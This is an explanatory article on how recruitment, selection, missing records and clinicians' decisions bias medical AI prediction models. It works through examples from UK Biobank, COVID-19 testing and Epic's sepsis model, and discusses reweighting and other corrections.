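# How biases in recruitment, data collection and clinical practice enter medical AI models

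## Research cohorts and how a model learns from them

A medical AI model is a computer program that takes data about a person, such as blood tests, past diagnoses or an X-ray image, and returns an estimate about that person's health. Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is present now, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. For instance, the British tool QR4 estimates a person's chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years, which helps a doctor decide whether to prescribe drugs. Researchers publish thousands of such models a year. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) count 381 prognostic models for COVID-19 from the first 15 months of the pandemic in *PROBAST+AI*, a checklist for appraising prediction models.

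Nearly all of these models learn from data on past patients or volunteers. Those data depend on who turned up and on what doctors chose to measure, record and treat. A model trained on them learns these patterns along with the biology. The result is bias, a systematic error that is in the same direction for many patients and does not cancel out as their number grows.

### Cohorts, hospital records and the target population

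A research cohort is a group of people whom researchers enrol under set criteria, collect data on and often follow over time. UK Biobank is the usual example. Its organisers took contact details from National Health Service (NHS) registers and posted invitations to 9 million people (Sudlow, Gallacher and colleagues, 2015, *UK Biobank*). Between 2006 and 2010 it enrolled 503,317 volunteers, about one for every eighteen invitations. They were aged between 40 and 69 and lived within roughly 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres.

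Each UK Biobank volunteer spent about two and a half hours at a centre, where they filled in a touch-screen questionnaire on topics from income to sleep, had an interview, took physical tests and gave blood, urine and saliva. Since then the study has followed them mostly by linking their data to NHS records of hospital admissions, cancers and deaths. It takes no new participants and plans to track the existing ones for at least 30 years. More than 22,000 researchers now work with the data. Models trained on it include Delphi-2M, which forecasts a person's future diseases from past ones.

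UK Biobank was designed to find causes of disease. Its age range was a compromise, old enough that many volunteers would soon fall ill but young enough that most were not ill already. Its size was based on a calculation that 5,000 to 10,000 cases of a disease would reliably reveal a factor that raises the odds of that disease by 30 to 50%. For finding such factors, a wide range of habits and circumstances matters more than closely matching the national population. A model that estimates one person's risk, for example as 8%, depends more on that match, and UK Biobank's volunteers were on average healthier and better off than the population they came from.

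Unlike cohort data, hospital records are not gathered for research. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) lists what a typical record holds, including demographics, progress notes, medications, vital signs, laboratory results and radiology reports. *Slow data public health* separates "designed" data, which researchers collect by a defined method, from "organic" data, a by-product of another activity, such as treating patients. Everyone in a cohort has the same blood test at the same kind of visit, sick or not, whereas a blood test appears in a hospital record because a doctor had a reason to order it. UK Biobank is a hybrid, since its baseline measurements are designed but most of its disease outcomes come from ordinary NHS records.

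The target population is the people on whom doctors will use the model, not the people whose data trained it. Few datasets come with a stated target population. *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* (Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues, 2026) gives one for Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, of 53,108,969 people, approximately the adult population of the UK. But the target depends on how the model is used. If a company trains a model on UK Biobank and sells it to general practices, the target population includes 25-year-olds, and UK Biobank has no measurements taken at that age.

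### Supervised training

In supervised training, a model learns from examples that pair inputs (such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan) with a label, which is the answer the model has to reproduce, such as a diagnosis code or a radiologist's reading. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, perhaps a dozen in a simple risk score and many millions in an image network. The training program compares each prediction with its label, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling.

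A common loss function is the logarithmic loss. If the model predicts a probability *p* of disease, the penalty is −ln *p* when the label is "disease" and −ln(1 − *p*) when the label is "no disease". For a patient labelled as having the disease, the penalty is 0.11 if the model predicted 90% and 2.30 if it predicted 10%.

Suppose 100 people have identical inputs and 8 of them carry the label "heart attack". The model must give all of them the same prediction, *p*, and the average loss is −[0.08 ln *p* + 0.92 ln(1 − *p*)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 0.08, so the prediction with the lowest loss is exactly the frequency of the label in the data. If 12 of the 100 really had heart attacks and the records missed four, a prediction of 8% still gives an average loss of 0.279, while the true figure of 12% gives 0.287. Training therefore moves the model away from the true rate because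 it correctly minimizes the loss on the recorded labels.

In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) treat medical image labels as a potentially noisy reflection of a condition that nobody observes directly. They point out that even a model with no error on its training data would reproduce the bias of the dataset. Improving the algorithm therefore doesn't correct this kind of error.

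### Wanted risk and learned risk

A little notation keeps the different sources of error apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a heart-attack model |
|---|---|---|
| X | the patient's true state | the condition of the arteries, blood pressure through the day, lifetime smoking |
| X* | the recorded inputs | one blood pressure reading, one questionnaire answer about smoking |
| Y | the disease or event itself | a heart attack within ten years |
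| Y* | the recorded label | a heart-attack code in a hospital or death record |
| S | 1 if the person is in the data, 0 if not | accepted the invitation to join |
| A | the treatment the person received | a cholesterol-lowering drug |

A doctor wants P(Y | X), the probability of the disease given the patient's true state, in the target population. At best, training gives P(Y* | X*, S = 1), the probability that the disease is recorded, given the recorded inputs, among people included in the data. Every mechanism by which bias enters a medical model makes these two probabilities differ.

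Treatment does not appear in the second expression, but it is in there. Written out over the possible treatments *a*,

P(Y* | X*, S = 1) = Σₐ P(Y* | X*, A = *a*, S = 1) · P(A = *a* | X*, S = 1).

The risk a model learns depends partly on how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. It is an average over the prescribing habits of the time and place, so it can change when those habits change, even if the disease does not.

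The harm from selection, the S in the formula, depends on what decides who joins the cohort. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, compare a target distribution, such as the US population, with a biased one, such as the patients of a single hospital, formed by selecting people from the target according to variables such as income, education or disability. The concern is the model's expected loss on the target minus its expected loss on the biased data. If age alone decides who joins, and age is among the model's inputs, the risk at each age is the same inside and outside the cohort, and a model trained on enough people of every age can still learn it. Predictions can go wrong when something outside the inputs affects both joining and health. Suppose that, among people with identical recorded inputs, half are well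 off with a 5% risk and half are poor with a 15% risk, so their average risk is 10%. If the cohort includes four well-off people for every poor one, the rate among its members is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7%, and the model will predict 7% for everyone with those inputs.

### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Two measures of performance recur throughout the literature, AUROC and calibration, and they respond very differently to these gaps. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event.

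Take ten patients, three of whom have a heart attack, and two models. Model B's predictions are simply model A's divided by four.

| Patient | Heart attack? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | no | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | yes | 30% | 7.5% |
| 5 | no | 25% | 6.25% |
| 6 | no | 20% | 5% |
| 7 | no | 15% | 3.75% |
| 8 | no | 15% | 3.75% |
| 9 | no | 10% | 2.5% |
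| 10 | no | 5% | 1.25% |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a patient who had a heart attack with one who did not. Both models put the right patient on top in 20 of them, the exception being patient 4 against patient 3, so both have an AUROC of 20/21, or 0.95. The predicted risks in model A's column add up to 3.0 heart attacks, which matches what happened. Model B's add up to 0.75. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of 20% or more, model A sends six patients for treatment, including all three who need it, while model B sends only patient 1. (Ten patients are enough for the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real model. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.)

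A real model can also rank patients well while giving them inaccurate probabilities. ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The 2019 article describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models ranked people almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men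 aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

Several of the gaps above shift many patients' estimated risks in the same direction. A cohort of unusually healthy people, or a record system that misses a fixed share of cases, can therefore make the predicted risks inaccurate while barely changing how the model ranks patients.

### Why more of the same data does not help

In the earlier example, people with a true average risk of 10% had a rate of 7% inside the cohort. With 10,000 such people in the data, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point, giving a range of roughly 6.5 to 7.5%. With a million, the margin shrinks to about 0.05 points, but the estimate is still three points too low. Extra data reduce random error, which falls with the square root of the sample size, but they don't correct a systematic error like this one.

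Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calculated how much accuracy a large sample can lose when it isn't random, using people's own reports of whether they would vote for Donald Trump. About 2.3 million reports, from 1% of eligible US voters, gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official vaccination records. Here too the larger survey did worse. It had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller, more carefully designed survey, which had 2,700.

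Our Future Health is a test of the idea on a medical cohort. Its organisers deliberately started recruiting in more deprived areas, and the 1.9 million participants whom Straub and colleagues analysed are nearly four times as many as UK Biobank has. Even so, the most deprived fifth of the population makes up 13% of the cohort, and 7.4% of its men smoke, against 13.2% in a national health survey. Straub and colleagues advise against using the cohort to estimate how common diseases are in the general population. However, across 18 pairs of conditions and known risk factors, such as respiratory disease and smoking, they found that the strength of the links correlated at 0.78 with those in UK Biobank. That is fair evidence that relative patterns carry over between cohorts, though both consist of volunteers, so the comparison would not reveal a distortion common to volunteers. A larger cohort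 does provide more people for studying rare conditions or small groups. Our Future Health has 668 participants with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, and UK Biobank has 266.

Developers need information from outside the cohort to close the gap. If census figures show that the most deprived fifth should be 20% of the data and it is 13%, a developer can count each of those people about one and a half times. This corrects only for causes of selection that the developer knows and can measure in both the cohort and the outside data, and Liu and colleagues observe that developers rarely know the whole selection mechanism.

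Testing on held-out members of the same cohort will not reveal the problem either, because those people also accepted the invitation and their labels come from the same records. Van Calster and McLernon's group consider it irrelevant to compare average predicted risk with the overall event rate in such an internal test, because the two will match anyway. The mismatch appears in external validation, when researchers test the model on data from people or institutions not involved in its training.

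## Who enters the cohort

People pass through several filters before their data reach a model, and each filter can select them by health. UK Biobank invited only people in a set age range who lived near an assessment centre. Most centres were in cities, which left out large parts of Great Britain, according to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024). Those invited then had to agree to take part and travel to a centre. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) lists homeless, severely ill and institutionalised people among those whom such barriers can exclude entirely. Volunteers also had to survive until enrolment, so the data contain no deaths at earlier ages (immortality bias).

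UK Biobank kept a few details about people who were invited but did not join. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) used them to calculate participation rates in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*. The rate was 6.4% for women and 5.1% for men. It was 9% for people aged 60 or over and 3% for those aged 40 to 44. In the least deprived areas 8.3% took part, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived.

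Researchers then exclude more people before analysis. In *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, Li, Dite and colleagues (2025) removed everyone with a cancer diagnosis before or at recruitment, which is standard in studies of new cancers. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) left out participants from Scotland and Wales, those who did not describe themselves as white, and those with missing answers, which reduced the sample for their genetic analysis from 502,645 people to 393,299. Each exclusion may suit the study's question, but a model trained on the remaining participants learns from a narrower group than the cohort's name suggests.

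### Healthy volunteers

To find out how much healthier UK Biobank's volunteers are than the population, Fry's group compared them with the Health Survey for England, an annual survey of a random sample. These are some of the figures for ages 45 to 54:

| | Men, UK Biobank | Men, population | Women, UK Biobank | Women, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current smokers | 15% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 32.2% |
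| Diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Past heart attack | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

At ages 70 to 74, the death rate in UK Biobank was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. Epidemiologists call this tendency for volunteers to be healthier than the general population healthy volunteer bias. It may fade as volunteers age. Li's group cite three long-running American studies in which participants had a lower risk of death than non-participants for the first ten years, but not after more than 30 years. UK Biobank has not been running long enough to show whether the same will happen there.

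### The enrolment ratio

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error that selection causes. Let X stand for the model's inputs, setting aside for now any mistakes in recording them. Among people with inputs X, the risk of disease inside the cohort is

Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has the outcome, S = 1 that the patient enters the cohort, and X the patient's recorded features. By Bayes' rule, P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) · P(Y = 1 | X) / P(S = 1 | X). The cohort therefore overstates the risk at a given X if patients with the outcome are more likely to enter than other patients with the same features, and understates it if they are less likely to enter.

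The same expression with Y = 0 gives the probability of staying free of the disease. Dividing one by the other cancels P(S = 1 | X) and leaves

odds of disease in the cohort = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, X).

The last fraction, here called the enrolment ratio, compares how likely people with and without the disease are to enrol, given the same inputs. Suppose 10,000 people have identical inputs and a true risk of 10%, so 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 don't. If 5% of those without the disease enrol, and those with it are half as likely to enrol (2.5%), the cohort has 450 people without the disease and 25 with it. A model trained on this cohort learns a risk of 25 in 475, or 5.3%.

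A prognostic model predicts future disease, so the disease cannot have kept anyone from joining the cohort. The ratio can still differ from 1. In the earlier example of well-off and poor people with identical inputs, it was 0.68, which is why a true risk of 10% came out as 7%.

The damage depends on whether the ratio is 1 for all patients, is the same for all patients but not 1, or varies between kinds of patients.

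### Selection on the inputs alone

If joining the cohort depends only on the model's inputs, as in the earlier example of selection by age alone, the ratio is 1 and selection does not change the relation between inputs and risk.

Low enrolment still makes the estimate of a group's risk noisier. If a group with a true risk of 10% has only 100 members in the cohort, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, however many other people are in the data. If nobody from the group enrolled, the model has to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues assume "common support", meaning that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the data.

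Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much this bias lowers a model's performance on two real datasets, an American telephone survey used to predict diabetes (70,692 people) and Mexican records used to predict COVID-19 (20,352 people). They excluded between 5% and 40% of the people from training, using a rule that depended only on the inputs, and trained a neural network on the rest. They then compared its AUROC on everyone with its AUROC on the kind of people included in training. The average drop was 2% for COVID-19 and 3% for diabetes, though in the worst settings it passed 6% and 10%. The drop was small when the excluded people were easy to classify, because they fell on the correct side of the model's dividing line even though it was trained without them.

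### Selection on the disease

If people with the disease are half as likely to enrol as people without it, whatever their input values, the enrolment ratio is 0.5 throughout and every predicted risk is too low.

| True risk | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

This kind of selection doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk. The AUROC also stays the same, because the cohort still contains fair samples of people with and without the disease, only in the wrong proportions. In a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds), the selection changes only the constant term, here by ln 0.5, or −0.69. A developer who knows the ratio can correct the predictions by adding 0.69 back to the constant term.

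Li and colleagues looked for such a shift in cancer. They followed 466,163 UK Biobank participants, all without cancer at recruitment, for a median of 12 years. They then compared the number of new cancers with the number expected from national rates for people of the same age, sex and birth year. There were 47,535 cases against an expected 52,840, a ratio of 0.90. Of the 25 cancer types examined, 15 were significantly rarer than expected, with ratios from 0.43 to 0.93. Cervical, lung, oesophageal, and head and neck cancers were all more than 30% rarer. Prostate cancer and melanoma were 20% more common than expected, perhaps because health-conscious people have more tests.

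A cancer risk model trained on UK Biobank inherits these rates. A model trained elsewhere and tested on UK Biobank can look wrong when it isn't. Li's group suggest this as a reason why lung and colorectal cancer models appeared to overestimate risk there, while a prostate cancer model, CanRisk-Prostate, appeared to underestimate it. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* tested the heart disease risk calculators QRISK3, PREVENT and SCORE2 on UK Biobank data. Predicted risks tended to be higher than observed ones, and the researchers warned of overtreatment. But accurate calculators would produce much the same result in a cohort of unusually healthy people.

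Li and colleagues propose using their ratios to scale the cohort's risks up to the national level. This is sensible for a model whose only inputs are age and sex, but it can overestimate risk for a model with more inputs. Suppose the risk of lung cancer is 5% for smokers and 0.5% for everyone else, and smokers make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the cohort. The average risk is then 1.4% in the population and 0.95% in the cohort, a ratio of 0.68. A model that includes smoking status as an input already gives smokers the correct risk of 5%, and dividing by 0.68 would raise it to 7.4%. The national comparison combines selection that the model's inputs explain with selection that they don't, and only the second kind needs correcting.

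### Selection on both

When the model's inputs and the disease both influence who gets into the data, the enrolment ratio can vary between kinds of patients. A model may then learn links that don't exist in the population, or miss ones that do. Epidemiologists call this distortion collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, in this case enrolment, and the bias comes from looking only at people with one value of it.

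*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals tested severely ill people, and health workers were tested often because of their exposure. Among people with a test result, health workers seemed to be protected against severe disease. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 10% of infected people become severely ill, whether or not they are health workers. Everyone who is severely ill is tested, as are 80% of mildly ill health workers and 10% of other mildly ill people. Among infected people who are tested, about 12% of health workers and 53% of others are therefore severely ill.

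| | Severe | Mild | True share severe | Severe and tested | Mild and tested | Share severe among the tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 8,100 | 10% | 900 | 810 | 53% |

Severe cases are 1.25 times as likely as mild ones to be tested among health workers, and 10 times as likely among everyone else. Suppose health workers had twice the risk of severe illness, with 200 severe cases per 1,000 people compared with 100 for others. Severe cases would then make up 24% of tested health workers and 53% of other people tested, so a model trained on these data would rank health workers as the lower-risk group. If severe illness multiplied the chance of a test by the same factor in both groups, only the general level of risk would be wrong, even though occupation and severity would both still affect who was tested.

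Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warn that the same thing can happen in data from hospital patients, from people who had a test and from volunteers. UK Biobank is an example. In the 2011 census, people born before 1950 were more likely than younger people to report poor health, but van Alten's group found that among UK Biobank's volunteers they were slightly less likely to do so. A likely reason is that older people in poor health seldom travelled to the assessment centres.

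Genetics provides a clearer check for recruitment bias because the right answer is known in advance. No known biological mechanism makes gene variants outside the sex chromosomes differ in frequency between men and women. Yet in UK Biobank and among customers of the testing company 23andMe, sex appears to be partly heritable through those variants. The effect is missing from datasets that enrol people more passively, and *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* attributes it to men and women volunteering for different reasons. In Schoeler's analysis, the apparent heritability fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, no longer distinguishable from zero, after correction for participation.

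Recruitment can link symptoms to infection in a way that inflates an AI model's measured performance. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, collected voice and breathing recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for the virus. Many came through the national testing programme, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. The correlation between having symptoms and having the virus was 0.66 in the cohort, compared with 0.15 in a simulated random sample of a population with 2% infected. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.846, but this fell to 0.619 when the researchers matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and reported symptoms.

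Researchers testing whether a classifier could detect COVID-19 from sound recordings built a test set with the mix of ages and symptoms expected in the general population. On this set, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.733, while a simple model using symptoms and demographic data had 0.757. The classifier had mostly learned to detect signs of illness that people could have reported themselves. By July 2022, the group had counted 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90.

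Chauhan and colleagues found the largest drops on artificial data, with an average of over 7% and a worst case of 22%. They describe selection as depending only on the inputs, but their published rule for the artificial data also uses the outcome. That probably explains part of the difference from the 2% and 3% drops on the two real datasets, although the data differ in other ways.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

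Researchers testing a new diagnostic method often run a case-control study, in which they choose how many people to recruit with the disease (cases) and without it (controls). If they recruit 500 of each for a disease that affects 1% of people, cases are 99 times as likely to be enrolled as controls (an enrolment ratio of 99), and a model trained on this data will assign a 50% risk to someone whose actual risk is 1%. If both groups are random samples, selection depends only on the disease, so it doesn't bias the AUROC, and researchers can use the known enrolment ratio to correct the predicted risks.

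A study can make a diagnostic marker look more accurate than it would be in practice if the cases are the most obvious ones and the controls are in excellent health. For example, a blood marker might average 0 in healthy people, 1 in people with other illnesses that cause similar complaints, 2 in early disease and 3 in advanced disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Comparing advanced cases with healthy people gives an AUROC of 0.98. A doctor needs to tell early cases from people with similar complaints, and for that comparison the same marker's AUROC is 0.76.

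Medical AI is prone to spectrum bias because clear cases are the easiest to collect and label, and so can be overrepresented in a cohort. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* lists spectrum bias among the design features that often accompany high reported performance in that field. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* advises treating high AUROCs as development estimates unless the study tested people like those doctors would screen or used samples taken before diagnosis.

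Studies with healthy controls don't always report higher accuracy than studies whose controls have other diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a meta-analysis, covered AI systems that detect osteonecrosis of the femoral head (dying bone in the hip) from medical images. The eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.93. The four whose controls had other diseases had slightly higher figures, 0.95 and 0.96. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, because the systems and patients also differed, and four studies are very few. Still, a condition that looks distinctive on a scan may be easy to tell from other diseases too.

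### Reweighting to the population

Researchers usually reweight a cohort by inverse probability weighting, which gives each participant a weight of 1 divided by the estimated probability that someone like them would join. At UK Biobank's participation rates, a participant from the most deprived areas would represent about 32 people, and one from the least deprived areas about 12.

Van Alten's group weighted UK Biobank participants to resemble the people who could have been invited. They took a random 5% sample of the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate, and kept the 687,491 people whom UK Biobank could have invited. They then fitted a statistical model to distinguish these people from UK Biobank participants, using ten characteristics, including education, region, home ownership and self-reported health, and combinations of them. They used the model to give each participant a weight.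 Weighting raised the share in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure of 9.3%, and cut home ownership from 89.9% to 75.3%, compared with 73.6% in the census. The group also compared 21 associations between pairs of characteristics in UK Biobank and in the census. All 21 differed, and weighting removed on average 87% of the discrepancy for yes-or-no characteristics and 78% for the others.

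The 87% reduction is probably too optimistic for a medical model, because the weights were fitted to the same characteristics used in the test. When the researchers left out both characteristics in a pair and re-estimated the weights, the reduction was 69%. The lower figure is a better guide for a disease that no census records, but it may still be too high, because the remaining characteristics, such as car ownership, are good stand-ins for the omitted ones.

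Weighting also reduces precision, because a few people with large weights dominate the result. After weighting, UK Biobank's 491,268 participants gave about as much precision as 157,000 randomly chosen people, or 32% of the original number. Schoeler's group built their own weights from 14 characteristics in the Health Survey for England. The weights ranged from 0.02 to 50 times the average, and the effective sample size was about 36% of the actual one.

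The choice of outside data also affects the weighted results. Earlier weights based on the Health Survey for England had barely changed the links between habits and mortality in UK Biobank. Census weights raised the estimated death rate of physically inactive people from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of the most active. Van Alten and colleagues attribute such differences to the census's higher response rate and to extra information such as region, one of the strongest predictors of joining.

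As noted earlier, reweighting corrects only for measured causes of joining, and the remaining error can go unnoticed. For example, among the people described earlier with a true risk of 10%, those with the disease might be half as likely to enrol in every income band because they feel too tired to travel. If a developer weighted the cohort by income, it would match the census on income perfectly, but the model would still learn a risk of 5.3%, and the developer could not detect the error from the weighted data. Van Alten and colleagues name personality as one possible unmeasured cause in UK Biobank. When developers know only some of the causes, the best they can do may be to put a limit on how badly the model could perform, as Liu and colleagues attempt. Reweighting also cannot correct for groups who are missing entirely, such as adults under 40.

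Poor weights can also do harm. Chauhan's group compared several corrections with no correction. Kernel mean matching, which weights the training data so that their averages match the target's, did worse than no correction on the COVID-19 data. Another weighting method did worse on the artificial data, and filling in the missing outcomes by imputation did worse on all three datasets.

Chauhan and colleagues propose that the model decline to make predictions for some patients. Their system, T-Net, trains one network to recognise whether a patient resembles those in the training data and another to predict the disease, and it refers patients who don't resemble them to a clinician. On the two real datasets, its AUROC stayed within 0.005 of a benchmark free of selection bias, but the researchers scored both only on patients like those in the training data, for whom prediction is easier. The patients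 T-Net refers get no prediction, which the researchers acknowledge could widen inequalities if those patients belong to marginalised groups. T-Net also needs data on the people who were left out, and it assumes, as reweighting does, that recorded characteristics determine who was selected, so both methods fail if an unmeasured factor influenced enrolment.

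## Gaps and timing in health records

How much a dataset contains about each person in it depends on their health and the care they received. A missing record or test can therefore carry information about the patient or their care. This is called informative missingness, and a model can use such gaps to help predict the outcome.

### How a record comes about

Before a blood result reaches a research dataset, a patient seeks care, a clinician orders the test, a laboratory system stores the result with a date and time, and a research team links that system to its study. Each step leaves a pattern in the data that a model can learn.

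Ill people see doctors more often, so their records have more entries, closer together. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) covers 297,861 participants in All of Us, an American cohort linked to health records. Measurements of the blood protein albumin were missing for 32.1% of those who later lost some ability to function and for 51.4% of the rest. A gap can also mean poor access to care. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from treatment centres were screened less often.

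The clinician then decides what to measure. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) covers 707 patients of one American hospital. All had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for homocysteine, an amino acid that routine blood panels don't include. Doctors usually order that test because they are worried about something, so a model can learn from the existence of a result, whatever its value.

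Health records reflect how a clinic works as well as the patient's condition. A diabetes code is dated to the diagnosis, which may come years after the disease began. According to *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, some staff were uncomfortable asking patients with HIV about their social circumstances, and the record systems lacked standard fields for the answers. Missing housing information may therefore reflect the clinician's habits.

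When a study links hospital records for everyone with general practice records for only some people, conditions that family doctors treat will look rare in the rest. Delphi-2M learned some differences of this kind between data sources. Research teams also fill in incomplete dates. If a patient remembers only the year of a diagnosis, the team might enter 1 July. This creates a cluster of diagnoses on that day, which a model can learn to recognise. Researchers have found an internal feature in one model that marks such dates.

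### When a test was ordered

Agniel, Kohane and Weber measured how much these traces can predict. They took all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year and checked whether each was recorded as alive three years after that year ended. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that merely having had a laboratory test was linked to survival for 233 of the 272 tests they studied (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die in 211 of these cases and less likely in the other 22, which included cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups.

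They then looked at timing. The white blood cell count is a common test whose result can be abnormally low or high in serious illness.

| White blood cell count | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
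| High | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood test result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal result at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is very ill, so the time of a test reflects the doctor's judgement of how ill the patient is.

The researchers built pairs of simple models to compare timing with results across all the tests. One model used the test's result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as abnormal. The other used the hour, day of the week and time since the previous test. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the 174 tests (68%) where either kind of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone.

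That figure depends on having two consecutive tests per patient, since the interval between them was the strongest single predictor. With only one test per patient, the hour of the test was the best single predictor for 104 types of test and the result was the best for 106. The models were also deliberately simple, each using one type of test and no diagnoses or medications, so they don't show that timing would matter as much in a full risk model. In most cases, a model with both timing and result did better than a model with only one of them.

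Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested the idea with larger models. They used 42.9 million hospital admissions and gave the models only administrative data, such as demographics and first-day charges, with no test results. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. Much of a hospital model's performance may therefore come from decisions clinicians had already made.

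### Clinicians' suspicion in the inputs

This matters most when the model is meant to warn the clinicians whose decisions it was trained on. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

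Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest prediction score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (high lactate can be a sign that tissues are short of oxygen).

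| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before that first order, the model did no better than chance at identifying patients with sepsis.

This happens because doctors often act on suspicion, before the record shows the signs that formal sepsis criteria require, such as organ dysfunction. At Michigan, at least one of these orders came before the criteria were met in 84.8% of sepsis stays. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the widely used Sepsis-3 definition.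 The orders go into the record at once, and Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. A test that counts every score up to the formal onset therefore gives the model credit for recognising patients whom doctors were already treating, a problem researchers call label leakage.

The Sepsis-3 label can depend on whether staff suspected an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected when staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Under that rule, a patient whom nobody suspects of having an infection cannot be labelled as having sepsis, however ill they are.

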